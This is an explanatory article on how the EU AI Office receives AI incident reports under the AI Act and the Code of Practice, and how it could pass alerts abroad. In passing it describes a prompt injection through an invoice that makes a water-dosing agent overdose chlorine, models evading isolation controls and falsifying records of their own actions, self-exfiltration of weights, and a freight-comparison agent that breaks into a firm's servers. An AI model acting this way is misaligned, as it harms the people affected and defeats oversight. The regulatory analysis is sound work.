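# The EU AI Office and Other Regional Regulators as Nodes in Global AI Incident Notification

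## The AI Office, the AI Act's rules for advanced models, and the idea of a notification node

AI incident notification means telling a public authority that an AI product has caused serious harm, so that the authority can investigate the cause and warn other users. In the European Union (EU), the authority for the most capable AI models is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The duty to notify it comes from the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the EU adopted in June 2024. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer with no base in the EU must appoint a representative there before placing one of the most capable models on the market. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and offer the same models worldwide, so a fault reported to the AI Office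 may also threaten users in Nairobi or São Paulo.

### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is slightly older than the AI Act, the law it enforces. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect in February 2024 and places the office within the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. The office has no legal existence apart from the Commission. Article 3(47) of the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands.

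A company that reports an incident to the AI Office has therefore informed the Commission, and a warning from the AI Office to a foreign government would be an act of the Commission. The EU's diplomatic service might also have a say, because the decision establishing the AI Office leaves the service's foreign and security policy functions unchanged.

The office is small for its remit. The European Commission's official web page, *European AI Office*, lists more than 125 staff in six units, only one of which is named for AI safety. Others work on robotics, health or innovation, so only some of the staff could handle an incident report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Lawmakers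 have since added a clause that promises the office "adequate resources", but the promise is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and includes no figure.

The AI Office has much more authority over models. Under Article 88, the Commission alone may supervise and enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office. For most products, EU law leaves enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check goods on sale in their own country. Those authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model but cannot use the powers themselves. In principle, this is convenient for a regulator outside the EU, which would have one counterpart to deal with instead of 27.

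### Models and systems

The Commission's exclusive powers cover general-purpose AI models but only some AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. An AI system is a working product that takes in input and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot and an insurer's claims software are separate systems, even if both use the same language model. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market, and "downstream provider" for a company that builds a model into its own system, whether the model is its own or another firm's. Thousands of systems from otherwise unconnected companies can rely on the same faulty model.

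National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the exceptions in July 2026 as the first major amendment of the Act. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same corporate group, and of AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. These rules leave some fields to national authorities, including critical infrastructure and much of finance. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer's own chatbot along with the model underneath, while national authorities still supervise the insurer's claims software.

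The distinction between AI models and AI systems matters for incidents because the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system* that leads to one of several listed harms, such as death. Lawyers dispute how that definition applies to models.

### Which models carry the duty

The Act exempts most general-purpose models from incident reporting. The duty applies only to those "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record and which could do large-scale damage, for instance to public health or security. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach that threshold in a little under twelve days if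 they worked together without loss.

A model that meets the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve. Smaller models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork if their weights are released for free download, but releasing the weights does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules.

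Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

### How much the Code of Practice and the guidelines bind

Article 55 does not specify a form for the report or a deadline in days. Companies look for that detail in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, and those that stay outside it must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. However, the European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption, which only formal European standards confer, would oblige the Commission to treat a company that follows the text as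 compliant unless the Commission could show otherwise.

In July 2026 the same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by legal act and give it general validity across the EU, which might have given the Code more legal force. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes its conclusion. Under Article 56(9), it can still set common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

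The Code still matters because the AI Office monitors whether companies adhere to it, and a company that hasn't signed it would probably struggle to defend reporting much more slowly than its competitors. Commission guidelines have a comparable standing. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act, which gives companies a good idea of how it will enforce it, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the law means. A deadline in the Code or an example in a guideline is therefore weaker evidence of what providers must do than Article 55 itself.

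### When the rules began to apply

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, just before enforcement began, that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR, adds the power to obtain access to a model and evaluate it. Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could read incident reports but could not compel the senders to provide more information.

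The AI Office used its new powers quickly. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who acts for model providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the incident duty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects and noted that several leading laboratories had just had widely reported security incidents. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI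 Act Newsletter #115*.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as systems used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for models.

### From an event in one country to action in another

A hypothetical case shows why a government outside the EU might want the AI Office's information. A water company in Portugal uses an AI agent, built by another firm on a large American model, to order chemicals and set their dose. A supplier's invoice contains a sentence that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent raises the chlorine dose, and forty people go to hospital. The model's provider traces the fault to the model, finds a filter that blocks it, and reports all this to the AI Office. A water company in Uruguay runs different software on the same model. In this example, Uruguayan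 law does not require the provider to report anything there. A two-line warning would be enough for the Uruguayan company to install the filter or go back to dosing by hand.

The provider would often warn its customers itself, but it may not know about the Uruguayan company, which could have bought access through a reseller. It also has a commercial interest in describing the fault mildly. A public authority can reach water companies that the provider has never heard of.

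Seven steps lie between the Portuguese overdose and a safer plant in Uruguay:

1. **Event.** The harm occurs.
2. **Detection.** Somebody notices it and connects it with the AI model.
3. **Report.** The provider sends information to its regulator.
4. **Intake.** The regulator receives the report and gets it to the right staff.
5. **Assessment.** The regulator judges how serious the matter is, what caused it and who else is at risk.
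6. **Alert.** The regulator warns authorities or users elsewhere.
7. **Action by the recipient.** Whoever receives the alert does something about it.

A company sends a report to its regulator, and a regulator sends an alert to others. If any step fails, the Uruguayan company remains uninformed. If each of the six steps after the event succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53 incidents in 100 would lead to action abroad.

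An authority that receives reports from companies is an intake point. It becomes a node when it also exchanges alerts with authorities elsewhere. The amended Act clearly makes the AI Office an intake point. Model providers report to it, and Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. The office also shares some of what it receives. When a provider reports an incident with a high-risk system that the office supervises, the new Article 75(1a) has the office pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of only one member state, where the provider or its representative is situated.

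The provisions on cooperation outside the EU are looser. Article 66(i) lets the European AI Board, a body of member state representatives, contribute to cooperation with authorities in non-EU countries. Article 78 leaves room for cross-border warnings and permits exchanges of confidential information with some foreign regulators, under certain conditions. In its decision founding the AI Office, the European Commission wanted the office to have a "global vocation" and gave it tasks such as promoting the EU's approach to AI and contributing to international cooperation on regulation. None of these provisions creates a general duty to warn other countries about an incident. The Digital Omnibus did not create one either, and it left Articles 55, 73 and 78 unchanged.

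The AI Office would serve as a node largely by choice, and how far it can do so depends on two questions. The first is whether an alert can lawfully leave the EU, since an incident report may be full of trade secrets and security details. The second is whether differences between reporting regimes leave some regulators unaware of faults that others know about, which might happen because other jurisdictions decide for themselves what companies must report, how fast and to whom.

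## Which events count as serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads "directly or indirectly" to at least one of four harms.

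### The four harms

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (consultation draft, September 2025) gives the fullest official explanation of these harms. It covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes model providers' reporting duty. But both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so the draft is still a good indication of how the Commission interprets it.

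The first harm is death or serious harm to a person's health. The Commission's examples of serious harm include a life-threatening illness, impaired body function, a condition that requires a hospital stay, and a psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities. The forty hospital admissions after the hypothetical chlorine overdose in Portugal would qualify.

A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. Critical infrastructure means the assets, facilities and networks that an essential service needs. The Commission considers a disruption serious if, for example, it might put lives in imminent danger. Signs of irreversibility include contaminated water, records that nobody can reconstruct, and equipment that takes years to replace. A twelve-hour national blackout that left every substation intact would probably not count,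 however costly it was, unless somebody died or suffered serious harm to their health. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, doesn't require a disruption to be irreversible, so a power company might have to report the blackout under NIS2 even if no AI provider had to report it under the AI Act.

The infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" is the only item on the list without the word "serious". The Commission still reads it as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The limit is meant to keep authorities from receiving a stream of reports that call for no action. This item is also unusual in describing a breach of law, so a provider has to reach a legal conclusion, perhaps about a customer's conduct, before it knows whether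 it must report.

The last category is serious harm to property or the environment. In the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Cultural value, people's livelihoods and knock-on effects also matter. For environmental harm, the Commission draws on existing EU directives and considers how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

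### A definition written for systems

Lawmakers first designed the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose, and added rules for models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that lawmakers did not adapt the definition of a serious incident to the new rules. For example, a thief could copy a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that essentially make up the model, without any AI system malfunctioning.

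The list of harms also probably excludes plain industrial espionage. Suppose that an AI agent breaks into a software company's servers, copies its source code and leaves. Nobody is hurt, the company is not critical infrastructure, and the servers work as before. That leaves harm to property, but Bastians and Herbosch observe that "property", at least in the rules for AI systems, appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's draft suggests the same reading but does not settle the matter. It refers to repair costs and purchase prices, which are measures for things one can buy and break. An attack that permanently wiped the servers would more plausibly count as property damage. If the copied files contained personal data about many Europeans, the provider might also have to consider fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection.

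### How the Commission and the Code add cyberattacks

Paragraph 103 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) addresses both difficulties. It replaces "AI system" with "general-purpose AI model", so a model provider must report any incident or malfunctioning of its model that leads to one of the four harms. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which are not in Article 3(49). These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters, which covers both someone stealing the parameters and the model copying itself out of its secure storage.

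The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for models with systemic risk, has a similar list. Measure 9.3 requires companies that sign the Code to report when they know or reasonably suspect that "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" one of the harms in the Act or to a serious cybersecurity breach. It also specifies that harm to health may be mental or physical.

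Paragraph 103 and Measure 9.3 are worded differently, which matters when the model is the attacker. Paragraph 103 requires a breach "related to the model", which most naturally describes an attack on the model or on the data centre that houses it. Measure 9.3 requires only that the model's involvement led to a breach, whoever the victim is. Bastians and Herbosch argue that paragraph 103 also covers attacks by a model, because the word "self-exfiltration" already implies that a model can be the actor. That seems reasonable, but Measure 9.3 covers such attacks more clearly.

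Neither document explains when a breach is "serious". Bastians and Herbosch suggest some signs of seriousness, based on a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models: the models evaded controls isolating them from the internet, many agents took part, and some falsified the records of their own actions.

### Literal and purposive readings

The Commission's guidelines and the Code do not bind the courts, so a provider could insist on the literal text of Article 3(49). The alternative is to read the provision purposively, in light of what it is meant to achieve.

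The EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's context and objectives as well as its wording. Bastians and Herbosch argue that incident reports exist to inform the regulator about systemic risks that the companies can see and it cannot, and that a definition tailored to AI systems would defeat this purpose. The rest of Article 55 supports their argument, because it obliges providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The AI Office could hardly supervise that duty if a provider didn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its model's weights.

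The literal reading is still reasonable. Article 3(49) is a closed list that does not include cybersecurity breaches. The reporting duty would also keep a purpose under this reading, because people almost always use a model through some system, and a chatbot that contributed to a death would count. Lawmakers could have added cyberattacks when they amended the Act in July 2026, a year after the Commission issued its guidelines. They changed other definitions in Article 3, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows, but not this one. That is only weak evidence for the literal reading, since they may have been content with the Commission's reading or may not have considered the question. However, a company that faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, could fairly ask for a clearer legal basis than a non-binding guideline.

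Of the two changes in paragraph 103, adding cybersecurity breaches is harder to reconcile with the Act's text and so probably less secure legally. Reading "system" as "model" is easier to justify, because Article 55 applies the term "serious incident" to model providers. The Commission justifies adding breaches by their "possible implications" for the provider's other duties on risk and security. This explains why the AI Office would want the reports, but not how the definition in Article 3(49) covers such breaches.

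A company that has signed the Code has less room to argue that a cybersecurity breach is not a serious incident, because the Code lists such breaches explicitly and calls purposive interpretation "particularly important". However, under the glossary of the Code's safety chapter, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation of a term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident". A signatory could cite that clause to justify not reporting a breach, but it would then have to explain itself to the regulator that monitors its adherence to the Code.

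### "Directly or indirectly"

The Act covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. Under the Commission's draft for high-risk systems, an incident is a cause if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it, even if a human decision came in between. For example, an AI system that misreads a medical scan can indirectly cause an injury if a doctor relies on the reading and chooses the wrong treatment.

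The draft covers harm from a system's intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but not harm from wrong and unexpected use. This limit is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use and whose developer can foresee a great deal of misuse. For instance, a provider that tests its model for hacking skills could hardly claim that its use for hacking was unexpected.

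The test is also awkward when several AI agents contribute to the same harm. Suppose that two agents, built on different companies' models, each send a command that would overload a substation by itself. The substation would still have failed if only one command had been sent, so under a strict reading of the test, neither agent caused the failure. The Commission's draft refers to the harm "in its concrete form", so one could argue that a single command would have produced a slightly different failure. But it would be strange for the duty to report to depend on such details.

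Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object more broadly that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence, while some of the most serious risks come from systems that react to one another. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms responded to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. They want the guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over many small events.

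Their criticism of the draft seems right, but causation is only part of the problem. Higher petrol prices are an economic loss, which Article 3(49) does not list, so the German case would probably be unreportable even if one algorithm had acted alone. The model rules also handle another of their examples better. State-linked hackers split an attack into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues doubt that the draft would make this clearly reportable. Measure 9.3 of the Code lists cyberattacks, so a signatory that recognised the pattern would have a much clearer duty to report it.

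The Code also lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI models as sources of risk. Signatories must therefore consider them when assessing a model, but they have to report them as incidents only if a listed harm or breach follows.

### Models outside the market and excluded uses

Article 55 does not require a provider to report an incident, however catastrophic, if the Act does not apply to the model. Article 2(1) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, which means supplying a model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that sells only in Asia therefore has no duty to report to the AI Office.

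When a model reaches Europe through another company's product, the original developer is normally the provider, according to the Commission. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the provider instead and would have to report incidents, even though it may know little about how the model works.

There is more disagreement about whether incidents involving unreleased models count. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and expects the provider to manage systemic risks from then on. Bastians and Herbosch cite the view that the Act's duties already apply while a company is developing a model for release in the EU, although the AI Office cannot enforce them until launch. However, Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a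 model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. A provider could rely on both to argue that an accident during training isn't reportable.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that never leave the company that made them, and examines the arguments on both sides. The Commission's guidelines support coverage in some cases, because a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that decides which European accounts to suspend would probably be covered.

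The opposing argument starts from the word "supply", since a company does not ordinarily supply a product to itself. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but Article 2(1) does not extend that phrase to models. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might invoke this exclusion for a model that helps to design the next generation of models, a use that Pistillo considers potentially concerning. The exclusion fits poorly if the legal or personnel department also uses the model, because research is then no longer the sole purpose. But a model used only for its developer's research could well fall outside the Act, even if it is very dangerous.

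Bastians and Herbosch argue that if an incident involves both released and unreleased models, the released model brings it within the Act, and the "relevant information" the provider must report includes what the unreleased model did. They would extend the reporting duty to incidents involving only unreleased models when the impact in the EU is foreseeable and substantial, but they are unsure that the current text allows this.

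The military exclusion in Article 2(3) has a different gap, because it covers AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes but does not mention models. Read literally, the exclusion leaves a company whose commercial model runs inside an army's planning software with all its duties as a model provider. But the same article protects the member states' powers over national security, and it would be odd if a failure of a system outside the Act counted as a serious incident under it. Theft of the model's weights would be easier to classify, since it concerns the commercial model and not the army's software.

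### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The Code refers to near misses in several measures, though the Act does not mention them. Signatories must take them into account when identifying systemic risks. After a near miss, a signatory may also have to reassess its safety framework, which describes how it manages those risks, or update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. A serious incident report must include any patterns the provider has detected that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

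None of these measures requires a report about a near miss alone. The AI Office might learn of one from an updated Model Report, but only if the provider concludes that the event has materially undermined its case for the model's safety.

Near misses are useful to a regulator because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries, examines near-miss reporting as one design choice. The volume of reports is a difficulty, because a popular chatbot may refuse thousands of dangerous requests a day, and each could be called a near miss.

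Bastians and Herbosch would require a report only if the near miss indicates a material increase in systemic risk. This would exclude routine refusals but leave the company with a difficult judgement. LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects to a similar test in California's law because developers cannot apply it with confidence, and prefers a list of observable events. An observable trigger, such as a model's escape from its test environment, would probably work better in the EU too.

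### Three invented events

**A stolen model.** A Canadian company sells a model with systemic risk in the EU through an online interface. A contractor copies the weights from a data centre in Ohio and sells them to a criminal group. The model is on the Union market, so the location of the data centre doesn't matter. On a literal reading, nothing reportable has happened yet, because no system has malfunctioned, nobody is hurt and the company still has its weights. But paragraph 103 and Measure 9.3 both mention exfiltration, so the theft is clearly reportable under them. If the contractor had stolen an unreleased successor that the company planned to launch in the EU, the Commission would probably still expect a report, though the company could answer that the Act excludes development work.

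**An agent could attack a firm in a third country**, the EU's term for a non-member state. For example, a Spanish retailer asks an agent, which runs on a model sold in the EU, to compare freight prices. The agent finds a password online, breaks into the servers of a shipping company in Kenya and locks out its staff for three days. The company restores everything from backups. None of the four harms fits well, because the disruption was reversible and no equipment broke. Measure 9.3 does fit, since the model's involvement led to a cyberattack, and a three-day lockout is probably serious enough.

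The provider might object that the harm occurred outside the EU. Article 3(49) and Measure 9.3 set no geographical limit, but Article 1 describes the Act's purpose as protection against harmful effects "in the Union", and the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market. The objection seems weak here, because the same agent is available to European customers and could attack a firm in Rotterdam next. If the AI Office accepted the objection, it would miss many of the incidents that foreign governments most need to know about.

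**A near miss in a laboratory.** Suppose a Belgian university uses a model to control its laboratory equipment. The model misreads a protocol and instructs a robot to open a vial of dangerous virus outside the safety cabinet, but a technician presses the emergency stop in time. This is not a serious incident under the Act because no harm occurred, and paragraph 103 does not change that because nobody breached any security. The Code would treat the event as a near miss if the model's developer learned of it. The developer would have to update its Model Report if the event materially undermined what it had told the AI Office about the model's safety. The same fault would have been a serious incident if the technician had reacted a few seconds later and been hospitalised with an infection.

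## What providers must send, by when, and what the AI Office does with it

In the hypothetical chlorine overdose in Portugal, forty people go to hospital on 1 March, and the American developer of the underlying model learns on 20 March that its model contributed. Article 55 now requires the developer to report "relevant information" to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act defines neither term. The Code of Practice gives its signatories much more precise instructions.

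### The contents of a report

The experts who led the drafting of the Code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, listed nine items that a signatory must record and report to the best of its knowledge:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best available estimate
2. the harm and the people or group it affected
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
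4. the model
5. the material that shows the model's involvement
6. the company's response so far and its plans
7. any action the company recommends to the authorities
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around
9. any related patterns that the company has noticed while monitoring the model

The initial report must contain the first seven items. If the company doesn't yet have some of the information, it must record what is missing. It can redact details where other EU law requires this.

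The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9 of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal suggests in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form should identify each report as initial, intermediate or final, since a company may send several about the same incident.

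The nine items don't include where the incident happened or which countries the model's customers use it in, both of which would help anyone trying to warn other countries. The chain of events would normally reveal the place, but the AI Office would have to ask about the customers. Item 7 is more useful for this purpose because the developer could recommend warning other water companies, though it doesn't have to recommend anything.

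A developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and it may be the last to learn of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI, and fraud victims do not normally complain to the company that trained the model. Signatories must therefore check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report incidents to them or to the authorities, and keep their records for at least five years.

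### The deadlines

The Code's deadlines for the initial report depend on the type of harm. They largely match those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems.

| Harm | Models (Code of Practice) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Not listed |
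| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the Portuguese case, the 15-day limit for harm to health would expire on 4 April, almost five weeks after the overdose. But if the contaminated water also amounts to a serious and irreversible disruption of the water supply, the developer has only until 22 March. It would have to make that legal judgement within two days, probably before it fully understood what had happened.

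Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for this. A developer that filed on 4 April and resolved the incident on 10 June would owe updates by 2 May and 30 May and a final report by 9 August. The root cause analysis would probably help another water company most, but the developer can leave it out until the final report if it isn't ready.

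The Code also allows companies to report later "in exceptional circumstances", but gives no examples. It lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one.

These periods are outer limits. Commitment 9 repeats the words "without undue delay", so a developer that had all seven items on the first day and waited until the fifteenth would meet the Code's timetable but might still breach Article 55. Other EU laws set shorter deadlines than the five days the Code allows for reporting the theft of a model's weights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and the NIS2 directive requires an early warning of a significant cybersecurity incident within 24 hours.

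### Who else receives the report

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies when a provider must also report to national authorities. Article 55 requires it "as appropriate", and the Code "as applicable". *Recital 115* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's introduction, mentions the Commission and national authorities without any such qualification, but a recital only helps to interpret the articles. In the Portuguese case, the developer would have good reason to inform the Portuguese authority, which supervises the dosing agent.

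Neither Article 55 nor the Code makes the AI Board, where all member states have a seat, a recipient of incident reports. The Board would hear of an incident indirectly, when the AI Office consults it, as it must before evaluating a model, or when the Commission shares information about fines "as appropriate". If the AI Office settled the Portuguese case in a few calls with the developer, these rules would not require it to tell the Polish government anything, even if Polish water companies used the same model.

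### The separate route for high-risk systems

The dosing agent would probably be a high-risk AI system, since its failure could endanger everyone who drinks the water. Once the high-risk rules apply, its builder would have to report under Article 73 to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Under the Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, the reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident itself. If that happened on 1 March, the builder's 15-day deadline would be 16 March, before the model's developer had heard of the overdose.

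Article 73 also protects evidence. The builder must investigate and correct the fault, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Commitment 9 has no equivalent rule for models.

The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately, even if it has taken no action, under the procedure that EU countries use for dangerous products. The Commission could therefore receive two accounts of the overdose weeks apart, one from Portugal and one from the developer. Nothing in the Code's nine items would link them, so the Commission's staff would have to notice that both describe the same event.

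For medical devices, and for some systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. If a faulty diagnostic device led to a death, the manufacturer would report it under the medical device rules, and the AI Office might not learn of it as an AI incident.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

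Since July 2026, the AI Act has required providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with the same deadlines. This rule would cover a recruitment tool that the American developer built on its own model. It would not cover the dosing agent, even if that developer had built it, because Article 75 leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities. These authorities also remain responsible for several other fields, including AI in regulated products, law enforcement, border control and the administration of justice.

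This change puts more reports in one place, but the authority in the country where the harm happened might not be notified. Suppose the recruitment tool unlawfully rejects thousands of applicants in Spain, and the developer's EU representative is in Dublin. Under Article 73, the Spanish authority would have received the report. Now the AI Office receives it, and the only authority it must forward the relevant information to is the Irish one. The change also applies only to high-risk systems. The AI Office would normally learn of a fault in an ordinary chatbot only if it was reported as a model incident under Article 55.

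Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it probably has little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Many existing systems may be exempt from Article 73 even after those dates. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends the exception to new copies of an old design. So if a private water company buys a dosing agent in 2029, and the builder sold the same version before December 2027, nobody may ever have to report the agent's failures under Article 73. Providers of models that were on the market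 before August 2025 have a shorter grace period and must comply by August 2027.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but on 26 September the Commission published only a consultation draft (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft came with a separate template from the one for models.

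### From dialogue to fines

After reading the report on the overdose, the AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

**Requests for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Because the power is tied to assessing compliance, it would be a doubtful basis for demanding an answer if the AI Office were satisfied that the developer had obeyed the law and only wanted to know which foreign water companies used the model.

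**Evaluations.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model if it lacks the information to assess compliance or wants to investigate systemic risks in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can obtain the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In the Portuguese case, evaluators could send the model hundreds of doctored invoices to see whether the developer's new filter stops them.

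**Corrective measures.** If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and EU representatives. The compliance clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. The omission may be a drafting error. As written, Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to order a developer to file a missing incident report, though the Commission could still request the information and impose a fine.

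An evaluation could take weeks. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must find a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and must find at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition could be a problem, since even a developer that follows the Act can have an accident. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because the Act's provisions on models do not mention interim measures and let the Commission set only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines.

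Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for intentional or negligent infringements and for failing to supply information, give access to the model or carry out a measure. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response.

All of these powers concern the developer and its model, so the AI Office could use them all without warning the water company in Uruguay.

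### When the provider stays silent

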